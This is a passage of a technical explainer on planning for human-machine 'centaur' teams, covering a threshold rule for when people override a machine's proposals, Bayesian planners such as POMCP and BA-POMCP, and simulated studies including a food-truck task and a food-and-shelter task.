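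2. They can override with some action $a$, which is worth $Q_h(b_h, a) - c_h$. When $c_h$ is the same for every action, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. The best override is therefore the person's own optimal action, and it is worth $V_h(b_h) - c_h$.

The person overrides if $V_h(b_h) - c_h$ is greater than $Q_h(b_h, a_m)$. Rearranged, this is

$$V_h(b_h) - Q_h(b_h, a_m) > c_h.$$

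The left side is the *value gap*, which is how much worse the person estimates the proposal to be than the action they consider best. If this gap exceeds the effort of overriding, the person overrides the proposal and takes that action. Otherwise, they accept the proposal.

When the car proposes to stay behind the lorry, the brisk driver sees a gap of about 0.5. The driver takes control and overtakes if $c_h$ is 0.3 but stays behind the lorry if it is 0.6, even though their opinion of the car's choice is the same. When the car proposes to overtake, the calm driver sees a gap of about 1.5 and overrules it at either value of $c_h$.

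So a person who lets a proposal through has only shown that the gap is no larger than $c_h$. They may agree with the machine, or they may disagree but decide that overriding it isn't worth the trouble. An override is less ambiguous because it also shows which action the person considers best.

The second half of the rule needs the condition on effort. Suppose steering is worth 5 to a driver and takes 1 unit of effort, while tapping the brake is worth 4.8 and takes 0.1. After subtracting effort, steering is worth 4.0 and braking 4.7, so the driver brakes even though steering is the better action. A machine that ignored effort would wrongly infer that the driver thinks braking is best. Çelikok and colleagues let the effort $c_h$ vary as long as it doesn't change the person's ranking of the actions.

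Hyperbolic discounting is another difficulty because the proof assumes that the value of a plan equals the reward now plus the value of the next step. This equation fails for a hyperbolic discounter, who will weigh the same rewards differently at the next step. The comparison still makes sense if $V_h$ and $Q_h$ are both what the person estimates now, expecting to stick to the plan they now prefer. A passenger who reasons this way is optimistic about their own consistency as well as about the car.

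### Ten rounds with an unknown driver

In an invented example of how the machine can use the rule, a car drives the same trip ten times with the same person, and all trips count equally. On each trip it can propose a shortcut, a detour or the person's own preferred route. The person estimates a value gap of 0.4 for the shortcut and 0.2 for the detour. The car estimates that the shortcut is worth 1.0, the detour 0.6 and the person's own route 0. The car loses $c_m = 0.2$ whenever the person overrides it. It knows all of this but not the person's $c_h$, which is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

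The override rule fixes the response of each type:

| $c_h$ | Shortcut (gap 0.4) | Detour (gap 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Overrides | Overrides |
| 0.3 | Overrides | Allows |
| 0.5 | Allows | Allows |

On a single trip, the shortcut is worth $\tfrac13 \times 1.0 + \tfrac23 \times (-0.2) = 0.20$ on average. The detour is worth $\tfrac23 \times 0.6 + \tfrac13 \times (-0.2) = 0.33$, and the person's own route is worth 0. A car that always chooses the route with the highest average value for the current trip therefore starts with the detour.

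If the person overrides the detour, their $c_h$ must be 0.1. They would override the shortcut too, so the car proposes their own route on the remaining nine trips and earns nothing more. If the person allows the detour, $c_h$ is 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. The shortcut's expected value on the next trip would be $\tfrac12 \times 1.0 + \tfrac12 \times (-0.2) = 0.40$, but the detour is now certain to earn 0.6, so the car stays with the detour. Further acceptances give it no new information, so it makes the same choice on every trip and never finds out whether this person would accept the shortcut, as one person in three would.

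A car that plans ahead proposes the shortcut first. If the person allows it, $c_h$ is 0.5 and the car takes the shortcut on all ten trips. If the person overrides it, $c_h$ is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, and the car tries the detour. This is worth $\tfrac12 \times 0.6 + \tfrac12 \times (-0.2) = 0.20$ on that trip alone, which is already better than nothing, and the response settles which of the two types the person is. Over the ten trips the two cars earn:

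| $c_h$ | Best immediate bet | Shortcut first, then adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $-0.2 + 9 \times 0 = -0.2$ | $-0.2 - 0.2 + 8 \times 0 = -0.4$ |
| 0.3 | $10 \times 0.6 = 6.0$ | $-0.2 + 9 \times 0.6 = 5.2$ |
| 0.5 | $10 \times 0.6 = 6.0$ | $10 \times 1.0 = 10.0$ |
| Average | $11.8 / 3 = 3.93$ | $14.8 / 3 = 4.93$ |

Trying the shortcut first loses a little with two of the three types and gains a lot with the third. A car given $c_h$ from the start would average $(0 + 6 + 10)/3 = 5.33$, only 0.40 more than the planning car.

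Whether the car tries the shortcut at all matters more than whether it tries it first. If the car starts with the detour and switches to the shortcut once the person has allowed the detour, it earns $-0.2$, 5.2 and 9.6 with the three types, an average of 4.87. The number of trips also matters more than the order. With only two trips, staying with the detour is better (0.73 against 0.67), because the car has too little time to benefit from what it learns. With three or more trips, it should try the shortcut first.

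The designer's choice of $c_m$ also affects how much the car tests the driver. When $c_m$ is above 0.4, the best plan is to try the safer detour first and the shortcut second. Above 3, the car never tries the shortcut. So if the designer penalises overrides heavily to spare the driver, the car learns less about the driver.

### What the optimism leaves out

Without the optimism assumption, the person has to predict the machine's next proposal, which requires a model of the machine's internal state and how it changes. But the machine chooses its proposals based partly on its beliefs about the person, so the person needs beliefs about those beliefs, and the machine needs beliefs about these in turn. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) develops interactive POMDPs for agents that model each other in this way. Because the beliefs can be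 nested without end, the optimal solutions are "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can get closer and closer to them but generally can't finish the calculation.

The derivation of the override rule substitutes the person's own optimal policy for everything the person would need to know about the machine, so the recursion of each side modeling the other never starts. Çelikok and colleagues mention a middle course, in which each side models the other to a fixed depth, and cite experiments in which people did not reason many levels deep about others.

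The assumption also removes any reason to override for the sake of later rounds, which matters a good deal in the example of the ten trips. By their own estimate, a person with a $c_h$ of 0.3 loses 0.3 by overriding the shortcut and then 0.2 on each of nine detours, for a total of 2.1. If the same person also overrides the first detour, the car wrongly concludes that $c_h$ is 0.1 and proposes the person's own route from then on, so the person loses only 0.6 in total. The person with a $c_h$ of 0.5 gains even more from this pretence, losing 1.0 on two overrides instead of 4.0 on ten shortcuts.

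If all three types behaved like this, the car would earn $-0.4$ whoever was in it, and its inferences about two of the types would be wrong. A machine-optimistic person never thinks of behaving this way, because they expect the car to agree with them on the next trip anyway. They expect this even after the car has proposed the shortcut for the tenth time, because nothing it does can lower their opinion of its future choices.

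### Do people follow the rule?

The sharp threshold makes overrides easy to interpret, but it doesn't allow for human mistakes. In the ten-trip example, one override of the shortcut reduces the probability that $c_h$ is 0.5 to zero. If the person overrode it by mistake, the car can't use Bayes' rule to raise that probability again, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

*MILE* (2025), a method for teaching robots through human interventions, uses a softer version. The person is more likely to intervene the more the value of their own action exceeds the value they expect from the robot's, and an intervention cost $c$ makes them less likely to do so. The probability follows a probit curve, the S-shaped curve that results when normally distributed noise blurs a threshold. If the noise in the driver's comparison has a standard deviation of 0.2, drivers with a $c_h$ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5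 override the shortcut with probabilities of 0.93, 0.69 and 0.31. After one override, the car still gives a $c_h$ of 0.5 a probability of 16%, and later trips can raise it again.

*MILE* also drops the assumption that the person sees the proposal. Showing someone a robot's movement without making it is hard and slow, so the person has to predict what the robot will do and decide from that whether to intervene. The centaur protocol fits some of its own examples better than others, because a navigation system can display a route and wait for an answer, while a car in the middle of a lane change can't easily do the same.

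*Q-OIL* (2026) raises a more basic objection, based on records of real people taking over from a learning agent. The ratio between the value of the agent's action and that of the best action was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened, which suggests that people weren't responding to the quality of single actions. Progress, measured as the change in the value of the state over the last several steps, separated the two cases better. In the paper's value curves, people took over after the value had stopped rising or had begun to fall.

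This doesn't directly refute the override rule. *Q-OIL* measured the gap with estimates of the true optimal values, while the rule uses the person's own estimates, which may be different. A person who is unsure of the state may also revise their belief when nothing seems to be working, which would widen the gap. But the simplest explanation of the finding is that people watch how the machine has been doing and take over when they no longer expect it to recover, which the machine-optimistic human can't do. A machine that relied on the threshold rule would attribute such a takeover to its latest action, even if the person had been losing patience for some time.

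### A machine that commits to its whole policy

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) presents the closest earlier model. An AI and a person share rewards but disagree about transition probabilities, and the AI's are correct. The person can override the AI, but doing so reduces the reward for both. The AI also knows exactly what the person believes, so it has nothing to learn.

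The order of play also differs. The AI commits to a policy for the whole task before the task starts, and the person observes the policy and chooses the best response according to their own model. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the AI as leader and the person as follower. Dimitrakakis and colleagues present the person's response as the end point of the person's adaptation to the AI. They do not claim that a driver would study a car's policy in advance.

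The two models predict different responses in the following invented case. A car in the slow lane proposes to move to the middle lane, and from there it will propose the fast lane. The driver counts the move to the middle lane as a loss of 0.1 and the move to the fast lane as a loss of 0.4, and loses $c_h = 0.3$ with each override. If the driver refuses the first move, the car will propose nothing else that the driver objects to. A machine-optimistic driver allows the first move, since 0.1 is less than 0.3, but then has to override the second, for a total loss of 0.4. A driver who knows the car's policy foresees this and refuses the first move, for a total loss of 0.3. The car could do better with this driver by committing in advance to stay in the middle lane, because the driver would then allow the first move. The same commitment would not change a machine-optimistic driver's response,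 because they already assume that the car will do as they wish.

The main result of the 2017 paper ranks three policies by how well they do in the real world. The joint policy that the AI and the person would follow if both had the correct model ranks first. The AI's best policy given the person's actual beliefs ranks second, and the naive policy, in which the AI acts as if the person shared its model, ranks last. The ranking allows ties, so knowing the person's beliefs never hurts the AI but may not help it.

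The paper also bounds how much the naive policy can lose compared with the best joint policy:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_1}{(1-\lambda)^2}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the AI's and the person's transition probabilities, and the norm adds up the absolute differences between their predictions for the situation and pair of actions where they disagree most. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the value used in the experiments, the bound is 800 times that disagreement. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 20 in total. The bound is therefore informative only when the disagreement is below 0.025, meaning the person misplaces less than 1.25% of the probability. The bound is correct, but it is almost uninformative for the people the paper has in mind, who substantially overestimate rare dangers.

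A further theorem gives a condition under which the AI can beat the naive policy. The AI takes the person's response to the naive policy as given and finds a better policy against that response. It then mixes some of this alternative into its behaviour, but not so much that the person changes their response. The guaranteed gain is larger when the person strongly prefers their current response to any other, and when the AI's change of policy matters little under the person's model.

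Finding the best policy is hard because what the person does now depends on everything the AI has committed to do later. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that the planning problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They approximate the best policy by working backwards from the last step. At each step, for each action the person might take, the algorithm looks for the AI's best randomised choice among those that would make the person want to take that action. It then keeps the best of these choices.

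In the simulated motorway, faster lanes carry more risk of an accident, and the person exaggerates that risk. The AI that planned around the person's error did considerably better than both the naive AI and a pair in which both members followed the person's mistaken model. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive AI did worse than that mistaken pair because the person kept correcting it. The two ended up driving as the person wanted and incurred the override penalties as well. A second domain, in which an agent gathers food and repairs a shelter, gave the same overall pattern. As the penalty for overriding rose, the person interfered less, so the results of the AI that planned around the person approached those of a pair in which both members had the correct model.

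Referees for the machine-learning conference NIPS had reservations about how much *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017) shows. In the reviews published with the paper, one referee found the bounds hard to interpret and asked for an evaluation on real-world data. Another called the experiments cursory and noted that the algorithm has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best policy.

An AI is also unlikely to know precisely what its user believes outside a simulation. An earlier working paper, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), reports from experiments that the AI does not need accurate beliefs about the person to be a useful helper. *Multi-View Decision Processes* ends by listing possible extensions: estimating the person's model, doing without commitment, and studying a person who learns to respond to the AI. Çelikok and colleagues took up the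 first two, but the person in their work does not learn about the machine.

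## How are these planning problems solved in practice?

The ten-trip example can be solved by hand because it has only three types of person and three proposals. Larger problems quickly become impractical to solve, because a complete plan must cover every possible history of actions and observations. For a car with ten actions and ten possible observations per step, there are 100 histories after one step and $10^{20}$ after ten. A BA-POMDP also has infinitely many hyperstates, so no finite table can hold a value for each. Ross and colleagues found a way to make the problem finite, but Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, note that the result is still very large.

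Ross and colleagues planned online, choosing only the next action from the current belief and planning again after each response. Their planner considered every possible sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed depth. Later methods also plan online, but they sample possible futures instead of listing them all.

### Planning by simulation

The best-known method of this kind is Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning, or POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010 for POMDPs with known probabilities. It requires a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state, observation and reward. Before each real action, the planner simulates many futures, each starting from a state drawn from its current belief. It records the results in a tree whose nodes are histories. For each action $a$ at a history $H$, the tree stores $N(H,a)$,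 the number of simulations that included the action there, and $Q(H,a)$, the average total reward that followed.

At each node, a simulation takes the action with the highest score

$$Q(H,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(N(H)+1)}{N(H,a)}},$$

where $N(H)$ is the number of visits to the node. The second term is a bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its size. Suppose the car in the ten-trip example has run 100 simulations with $c = 2$. It has tried the shortcut 60 times for an average of 4.9, the detour 30 times for 4.8, and the person's own route ten times for 4.3. The bonuses are 0.55, 0.78 and 1.36, so the own route has the highest score and gets the next simulation. This exploration takes place only in the simulator, so a bad proposal costs a little computing time and annoys nobody.

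When a simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds a node for it and finishes the simulation with a *rollout*, which chooses actions by a quick rule, often at random. The planner then updates the averages at every node the simulation passed through. After a set time or number of simulations, the machine takes the action with the highest average at the root.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) explains that the method is appealing because its complexity does not depend on the size of the state space. With enough simulations, the averages also converge on nearly optimal values, but a limited number leaves them noisy because each simulation draws a different person. In the ten-trip example, starting with the shortcut eventually earns $-0.4$, 5.2 or 10.0, depending on the person. Even if every simulation already followed the best plan after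 the first trip, the planner would need about 460 simulations of each option to distinguish the shortcut (4.93 on average) from the person's own route (4.40) with reasonable confidence, and about 30,000 of each to distinguish it from the detour (4.87). Choosing the detour instead of the shortcut, however, lowers the average by only 0.07.

### Drawing one person per simulation

POMCP needs a simulator, which a machine lacks if it doesn't know the probabilities. Katt and colleagues' extension, BA-POMCP, starts each simulation by drawing a hyperstate from the belief, meaning a state together with a set of counts. It uses the counts to simulate each step and updates them as it goes. It has to copy the counts first so that these updates don't change the real belief. With 100 states, ten actions and ten observations, each simulation can require copying a million counts.

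*Root sampling of the model* avoids the copying. At the start of each simulation, the planner uses the counts to draw one complete set of probabilities, which it keeps fixed until the simulation ends. The planner can still account for future learning because each sequence of simulated responses is as likely as it would be if the counts were updated along the way. In the two-morning example, the car's counts for the back road were (1,1). If the car updates them after the first morning, the probability of two acceptances in a row is $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$. With root sampling, each simulation draws an acceptance rate $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it on both mornings, so the probability of two acceptances is the average of $p^2$, which is also $1/3$.

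The tree reflects what the car would learn from each response. Most simulations that reach the node "accepted on the first morning" drew a high $p$, so their acceptance rate after that node is two thirds, the same as if the car had raised a count. Katt and colleagues prove the general result that, as the number of simulations grows, the distribution of simulated histories converges on the one that updating the counts would produce.

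*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) introduced root sampling to Bayes-adaptive planning, and also "lazy" sampling, which draws each part of the model only when a simulation uses it. Katt and colleagues later extended both ideas to problems with hidden states. They also tried keeping the counts but storing them more efficiently, as a link to one shared table plus a short list of recent changes.

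### The whole loop

Çelikok and colleagues adapted root sampling to centaurs by drawing a candidate person $\theta$ in place of a table of probabilities. In outline, with the person's internal state treated as part of $s$, the procedure is:

```
particles = K guesses (s, θ) drawn from the prior

at every real step:
    tree = empty
    repeat for the chosen number of simulations:
        draw (s, θ) from particles and keep θ fixed
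        until the depth limit:
            a_m = proposal with the highest score (or a rollout rule)
            a_h = how person θ responds to a_m in s
            a_c = a_m if a_h is noop, otherwise a_h
            s, o, reward = simulator(s, a_c)
        update N and Q at every node along the path

    make the proposal with the highest Q at the root
    observe the real response and the real outcome
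    particles = K guesses that reproduce what happened
```

The last line is a *particle filter*. The particles represent the belief, so if 923 out of 1,000 have a brisk driver, the probability of "brisk" is 92.3%. Katt and colleagues describe the usual way to update them, *rejection sampling*. The machine draws a particle, simulates the action it actually took, and keeps the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has $K$ particles again.

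For the driver who pressed the throttle behind the lorry, about 43% of the attempts would match, so refilling a set of 1,000 particles would take about 2,300 attempts. If the machine's model had given the driver's response a probability of only 1 in 1,000, refilling the set would take about a million attempts. The filter is therefore slowest when the person does something surprising, and it fails when no particle can reproduce their response.

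### Solving each candidate person in advance

The line that computes $a_h$ takes most of the computing time, because predicting an override means solving the person's own planning problem. Doing this inside every simulation would be far too slow, so Çelikok and colleagues choose a set of candidate people before the interaction starts, solve each one's planning problem and store the responses. The machine then looks up these responses while working with the real person.

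A finite set can be enough because many people with different parameter values behave alike. In the ten-trip example, anyone with a $c_h$ of at least 0.2 but below 0.4 rejects the shortcut and allows the detour, so the machine gains nothing by telling 0.25 from 0.35. Çelikok and colleagues call such groups *behavioural equivalence classes*. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many ways to assign a response to each proposal in each state, so even a continuous range of people falls into finitely many classes. This holds exactly when the person can see the state, as in both of the paper's experiments. When the state is hidden, a response can depend on everything the person has seen, and over an unlimited future the number of classes may be infinite.

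For the passenger with the weakness for doughnuts, Çelikok and colleagues used 2,000 particles, combining 400 values of the hyperbolic steepness $k$ with five values of $c_h$. These particles cover only six behavioural classes. In their second experiment, the task of gathering food and repairing a shelter, they used 1,200 particles, combining 12 degrees of error in the person's probabilities with 100 values of $c_h$. Together the two experiments took about 12 hours on one core of a laptop. That is modest for research, but driving requires fast decisions, and the paper doesn't report how long a single decision took.

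The classes also depend on the task. On the doughnut map, every passenger with a $k$ of 2 or more gives in at the shop. On a map with different distances, some of those passengers might resist, so a machine that knows someone's class on one map may still be unsure what they will do on another.

The other risk is that none of the candidates resembles the real person. Çelikok and colleagues suggest refreshing the set by making small changes to existing candidates. The machine would then have to solve the new candidates' problems during the interaction, so they also propose training a neural network beforehand to predict the responses. Their experiments didn't use the network, and the shelter task didn't need a refresh because the initial candidates covered the possibilities well.

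### Hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Computing the passenger's values raises another problem, because the standard equation for $V$ fails under hyperbolic discounting. Çelikok and colleagues get around this with a result from a 2019 paper by William Fedus and colleagues. A hyperbolic discount is a weighted mix of exponential ones:

$$\frac{1}{1+kt} = \int_0^1 w(k,\lambda)\,\lambda^t\,d\lambda, \qquad w(k,\lambda) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lambda^{\frac{1}{k}-1}.$$

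They use the standard equation to solve the task for each value of $\lambda$ in a grid, then add up the resulting $Q$ functions with these weights. They reuse the same grid for all 400 values of $k$, which saves a lot of computation.

The identity is exact for the value of a fixed plan, but Çelikok and colleagues apply it to $Q$ functions that are each calculated for the best behavior under their own $\lambda$. Suppose a person with $k = 1$ can choose between 8 points one step away and 20 points four steps away. Both are worth 4 to this person. When $k = 1$, all values of $\lambda$ have equal weight. The 8 points are the better choice when $\lambda$ is below about 0.74, and the 20 points are better above that, so averaging the best values gives about 5.3, which is more than either option is worth.

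The method can therefore overestimate what a person expects from the future. Some of the error cancels in the value gap, the difference between two such estimates, but the paper doesn't measure how much remains. The approximation does reproduce the stop for a doughnut at high values of $k$.

### Shorter simulations

Random rollouts were also poorly suited to the doughnut task. A car that turns at random rarely reaches the vegan restaurant, so most simulations are little help in comparing the routes. Çelikok and colleagues replaced the rollouts with an estimate based on the distance to the restaurant. In the shelter task they used the machine's own $Q$ function. If that function is computed only from the machine's model of the task, its values leave out the possibility that someone will overrule the machine beyond the edge of the search tree. This is similar to the optimism of the machine-optimistic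 human.

In one version of the shelter task, the person and the machine both had the correct model of the task. A machine that planned without considering the person still did worse than the person's own policy, because its search had not found the best actions. Çelikok and colleagues point out that the person's overrides can therefore help even when the machine's model of the task is correct.

### Tracking only compliance

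*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the belief much further. In its game, a person steers a robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery patches. The person and the robot each misjudge some of these hazards. The person chooses a move, and the robot then carries it out, blocks it or makes a different one. The planner, Bayes-POMCP, keeps a belief only about how likely the person is to go along with the robot's interventions. It treats the effects of moves as known and leaves out all other unknowns about the person.

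Each particle is a Beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes. It starts with counts of (1,1) for complying and opposing. In its simulations, the planner draws a particle to predict whether the person will comply. A simulated person who opposes the robot is equally likely to check the ice with a sensor or to move in the opposite direction.

Natarajan and colleagues compared this with a planner that had no model of the person, on an ordinary desktop computer with simulated people. On the 8×8 map the results were:

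| Planner | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-POMCP | 100 | 0.79 | 79.8 |
| Bayes-POMCP | 500 | 3.24 | 82.7 |
| No model of the person | 100 | 0.15 | 18.3 |
| No model of the person | 500 | 0.71 | 35.3 |

Planning with a model of the person more than doubled the reward for roughly the same computing time, but made little difference on a 4×4 map. The planner without a model assumed that people act at random and also never updated a belief, so some of the gain may come from assuming that people act sensibly rather than from learning about them. Natarajan and colleagues chose 100 simulations for their studies with real people, where the robot had to respond within about a second.

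A robot that tracks only how likely a person is to comply cannot determine why they oppose it. Someone who sees a safer path looks the same as someone who dislikes being interrupted, although the robot should yield to the first and perhaps try explaining itself to the second. The estimate also responds more and more slowly to changes in the person's trust, because the counts it is based on only grow.

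### A simulated person who plans too

Lee and colleagues developed the planner TICC-MCP for a robot that helps a person while unsure of the person's goal and abilities. In their experiments, the robot and the person collect items from a shopping list that only the person knows. TICC-MCP estimates the values of the person's actions during the search instead of solving the person's problem in advance. At each node of the search tree, it keeps separate values and visit counts for these actions under each possible list. Once a simulation has drawn a list, the planner chooses the person's next action from that list's values, using the same kind of score that POMCP uses for the robot. It then uses the counts that represent the person's abilities to sample whether the action succeeds.

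The simulated person therefore gets better at pursuing each list as the search continues. This removes the offline stage, and the planner handled a task with more than $10^{10}$ world states. But the simulations are divided among the lists. Lee and colleagues used between 5,000 and 50,000 simulations, and with ten equally likely lists, 5,000 simulations leave only about 500 for each. The robot's averages also include results from early in the search, when the simulated person is still trying out poor actions.

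The shortcut also requires the person and the robot to have the same objective. The planner updates both sets of values with the same total reward, so it could not represent the passenger with the weakness for doughnuts, who discounts rewards differently from the car. Lee and colleagues also assume that the real person follows a fixed policy, which avoids the problem of each side modeling the other without end.

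### Moving the work into training

All these planners search again before every action. The alternative is to train a neural network beforehand to act well under uncertainty. Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues introduced an influential early version, VariBAD, in 2020. It trains on many related tasks; for a centaur, each task could be a simulated person. One network turns the history so far into an approximate belief about the current task, and a policy uses this belief and the state to choose actions. Because training maximises reward over the whole interaction, the policy can learn to take actions for the information they reveal. Once trained, it needs no search, but it is not guaranteed to handle a person unlike those it trained on.

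*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent's policies separately from its belief about which team and task it faces. The agent replaces one member of a team with no chance to coordinate first, and must identify the team and task from several it knows. An earlier method did this with Bayes' rule and a hand-built POMDP for each combination of team and task, which limited it to about 4,800 states. RecBayes records what the agent sees while training with each team and uses the recordings to train a network that estimates the probability of each team and task. The agent then mixes the policies it has learned for them, weighted by those probabilities. In simulated foraging and hunting games, this worked with up to about 970,000 states.

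The mixing step gives up planned exploration because each policy acts as if the team were already known. In the ten-trip example, a car that mixed the best policies for the three types, with exact beliefs, would at first make each of the three proposals a third of the time. It would learn about the person only as a side effect of its proposals. It would average about 4.47, compared with 4.93 for the car that plans its tests and 3.93 for the car that only takes the best immediate bet.

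Ribeiro and colleagues report that RecBayes performed nearly optimally in 10 of 12 settings with one learning algorithm and 11 of 12 with another. Their scale is generous, though, because it runs from 0 for an agent acting at random to 1 for the teammate that RecBayes replaced, and the random agent is extremely slow. In one foraging setting, RecBayes needed 34 steps on average, compared with nine for the original teammate and 412 for the random agent, so it scored 0.94. An agent with the same kind of policy that knew the task in advance needed 22 steps, so about half of RecBayes's 25-step delay relative to the original teammate came from having to identify the task. The teammates were all scripted programs following one of three strategies, so the results don't show whether the network could recognise types of people.

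### Helping to build one of $10^{400}$ houses

Listing the candidate goals doesn't work when there are too many of them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps a person build a house in an environment based on Minecraft, where only the person knows the design. The building area is 11×10×10 blocks with ten block types, counting air, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players share a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change. With a fixed model of how the person acts, the assistant's problem is again a POMDP with a hidden goal.

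Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. It learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house were wrong and lost points. The rewards were also noisy because they depended on the person's actions as well as the machine's. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal while also learning to act on its predictions.

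AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, the program that combined tree search with a neural network to master chess and Go, by adding outputs that predict the person's next action and the reward. The search uses these predictions to simulate how the building might continue. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses that were not in the training set, using a simulated builder trained to imitate people:

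| Assistant | House completed | Builder's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search when used | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row suggests that the search was needed only during training, because the trained network did just as well without it. Dropping the search removes most of the computation from the interaction, which is when the other planners have to do theirs.

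In a study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to build a house. The players rated it as much more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate people, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The player's correction works much like an override in a centaur, but the only hidden variable AssistanceZero infers from it is the design of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues instead put the player's biases, ability and readiness to intervene into the model of human behaviour they train the assistant with. They found that the choice of human model affected how helpful the assistant became, and the best models combined imitation of real players with tree search.

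## What do simulations show about learning a partner's type?

With a simulated person, the experimenter sets the type and can check whether the machine infers it correctly. Çelikok and colleagues tested their centaur with two simulated people, a passenger who gives in to the temptation of doughnuts and someone who overestimates the risk of moving around. They ran each experiment with 19 random seeds. The machine was given the task's rewards but had to infer both the person's bias and $c_h$, the cost of overriding. The simulated people followed the override rule exactly.

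### Food Truck: the passenger and the doughnut shop

The doughnut example takes place on a small grid of streets with a vegan restaurant, a noodle café and two identical doughnut shops. The passenger likes the vegan restaurant best and the noodle café least. A meal pays out in two parts, one step apart, and Çelikok and colleagues set the rewards as follows:

| Place | On entering | One step later | Total |
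|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan restaurant | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| Doughnut shop | +10 | −10 | 0 |

Eating a doughnut gives pleasure followed by equal regret, while the vegan meal takes some effort and is rewarding afterwards. Each step also reduces the reward by 0.1.

The simulated passenger discounts rewards hyperbolically, by $1/(1+kt)$, with $k = 7.5$. The weight on a reward drops steeply at first, to 12% of its full value one step away and 6% two steps away, but then levels off, falling only from 1.3% to 1.2% between ten steps and eleven. So when both places are far away, the passenger mostly compares the totals, but next to the shop the immediate pleasure outweighs everything that comes later.

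Suppose the restaurant is always four steps further away than the shop (the distances are invented, and the small cost per step is left out):

| Distance to shop and restaurant | Value of the doughnut | Value of the vegan meal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10 steps | 10/46 − 10/53.5 = 0.03 | −10/76 + 20/83.5 = 0.11 |
| 1 and 5 steps | 10/8.5 − 10/16 = 0.55 | −10/38.5 + 20/46 = 0.18 |

The passenger's preference reverses within five steps, as it did in the example with 10 and 20 dollars. At the shop door, a passenger with a $k$ of 0.5 would still choose the restaurant, by 2.14 to 1.67.

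By the same arithmetic, a car could help, but it has to act early, while the passenger still agrees with it about where to eat. At the shop, driving on has a value gap of about 0.38, so a passenger with a $c_h$ of 0.3 takes the wheel. Six steps away, the same passenger still expects to eat at the restaurant. If the car then proposes a detour that avoids the shop and takes two steps longer, the value of the trip drops only from 0.108 to 0.093, which is too little for the passenger to override the car.

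On the map that Çelikok and colleagues used, the route depended on $c_h$ in this way:

| $c_h$ | Response of a passenger with a high $k$ | Route the centaur learns |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Overrides whenever they disagree | Stops at the doughnut shop |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | Refuses the direct route but allows the detour | Detour to the vegan restaurant |
| Above 0.4 | Allows the direct route | Direct to the vegan restaurant |

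In the middle range, the car tried the direct route in the first episodes, and the passenger overrode it. The car then updated its belief and took the detour in later episodes. Without discounting, the detour's extra steps reduce the total reward by 0.2, while the vegan meal is worth 10 more than the doughnut. That is a large gain when judged by the goal the passenger stated at the start, though one could judge it by other standards.

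Learning changes where the passenger eats only in this middle range. Above 0.4, a car that knew nothing about its passenger would take the direct route and get there too. Up to 0.2, the passenger ends up at the doughnut shop whatever the car has learned, but a car that has learned this can save them from having to take over.

### Food Shelter: a person who fears the wrong moves

The other experiment reuses the food-and-shelter task of Dimitrakakis and colleagues. The person and the machine control a single figure on a grid. The figure can move straight or diagonally, but any move fails with probability 0.1 and puts it on a random neighbouring square. Food gives a reward of 1 and reappears in random places. The shelter collapses with probability 0.1, which brings a penalty of 0.1 per step until the figure returns to rebuild it.

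The person believes the moves are riskier than that. Çelikok and colleagues add an error $\epsilon$ to the failure rate the person expects for straight moves, and $2\epsilon$ for diagonal ones. They chose $\epsilon = 0.45$, the value at which the person had done worst in the earlier experiments, so the person thinks straight moves fail 55% of the time and diagonal moves always fail. The person also intervenes readily, with a $c_h$ of only 0.05, and the machine loses $c_m = 0.2$ with each intervention. The machine started with a uniform belief over $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.45 and $c_h$ from 0 to 0.5.

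In runs of 100 steps, the machine identified the person's type within about the first ten. Its return stayed higher than that of the person acting alone or of a "naive" machine, which carried out its own plan as if nobody could overrule it. According to Çelikok and colleagues, the gain came from states in which the machine could get the person to allow a diagonal move. With a $c_h$ of 0.05, these can only be states where the person thinks a diagonal move is almost as good as their own best action.

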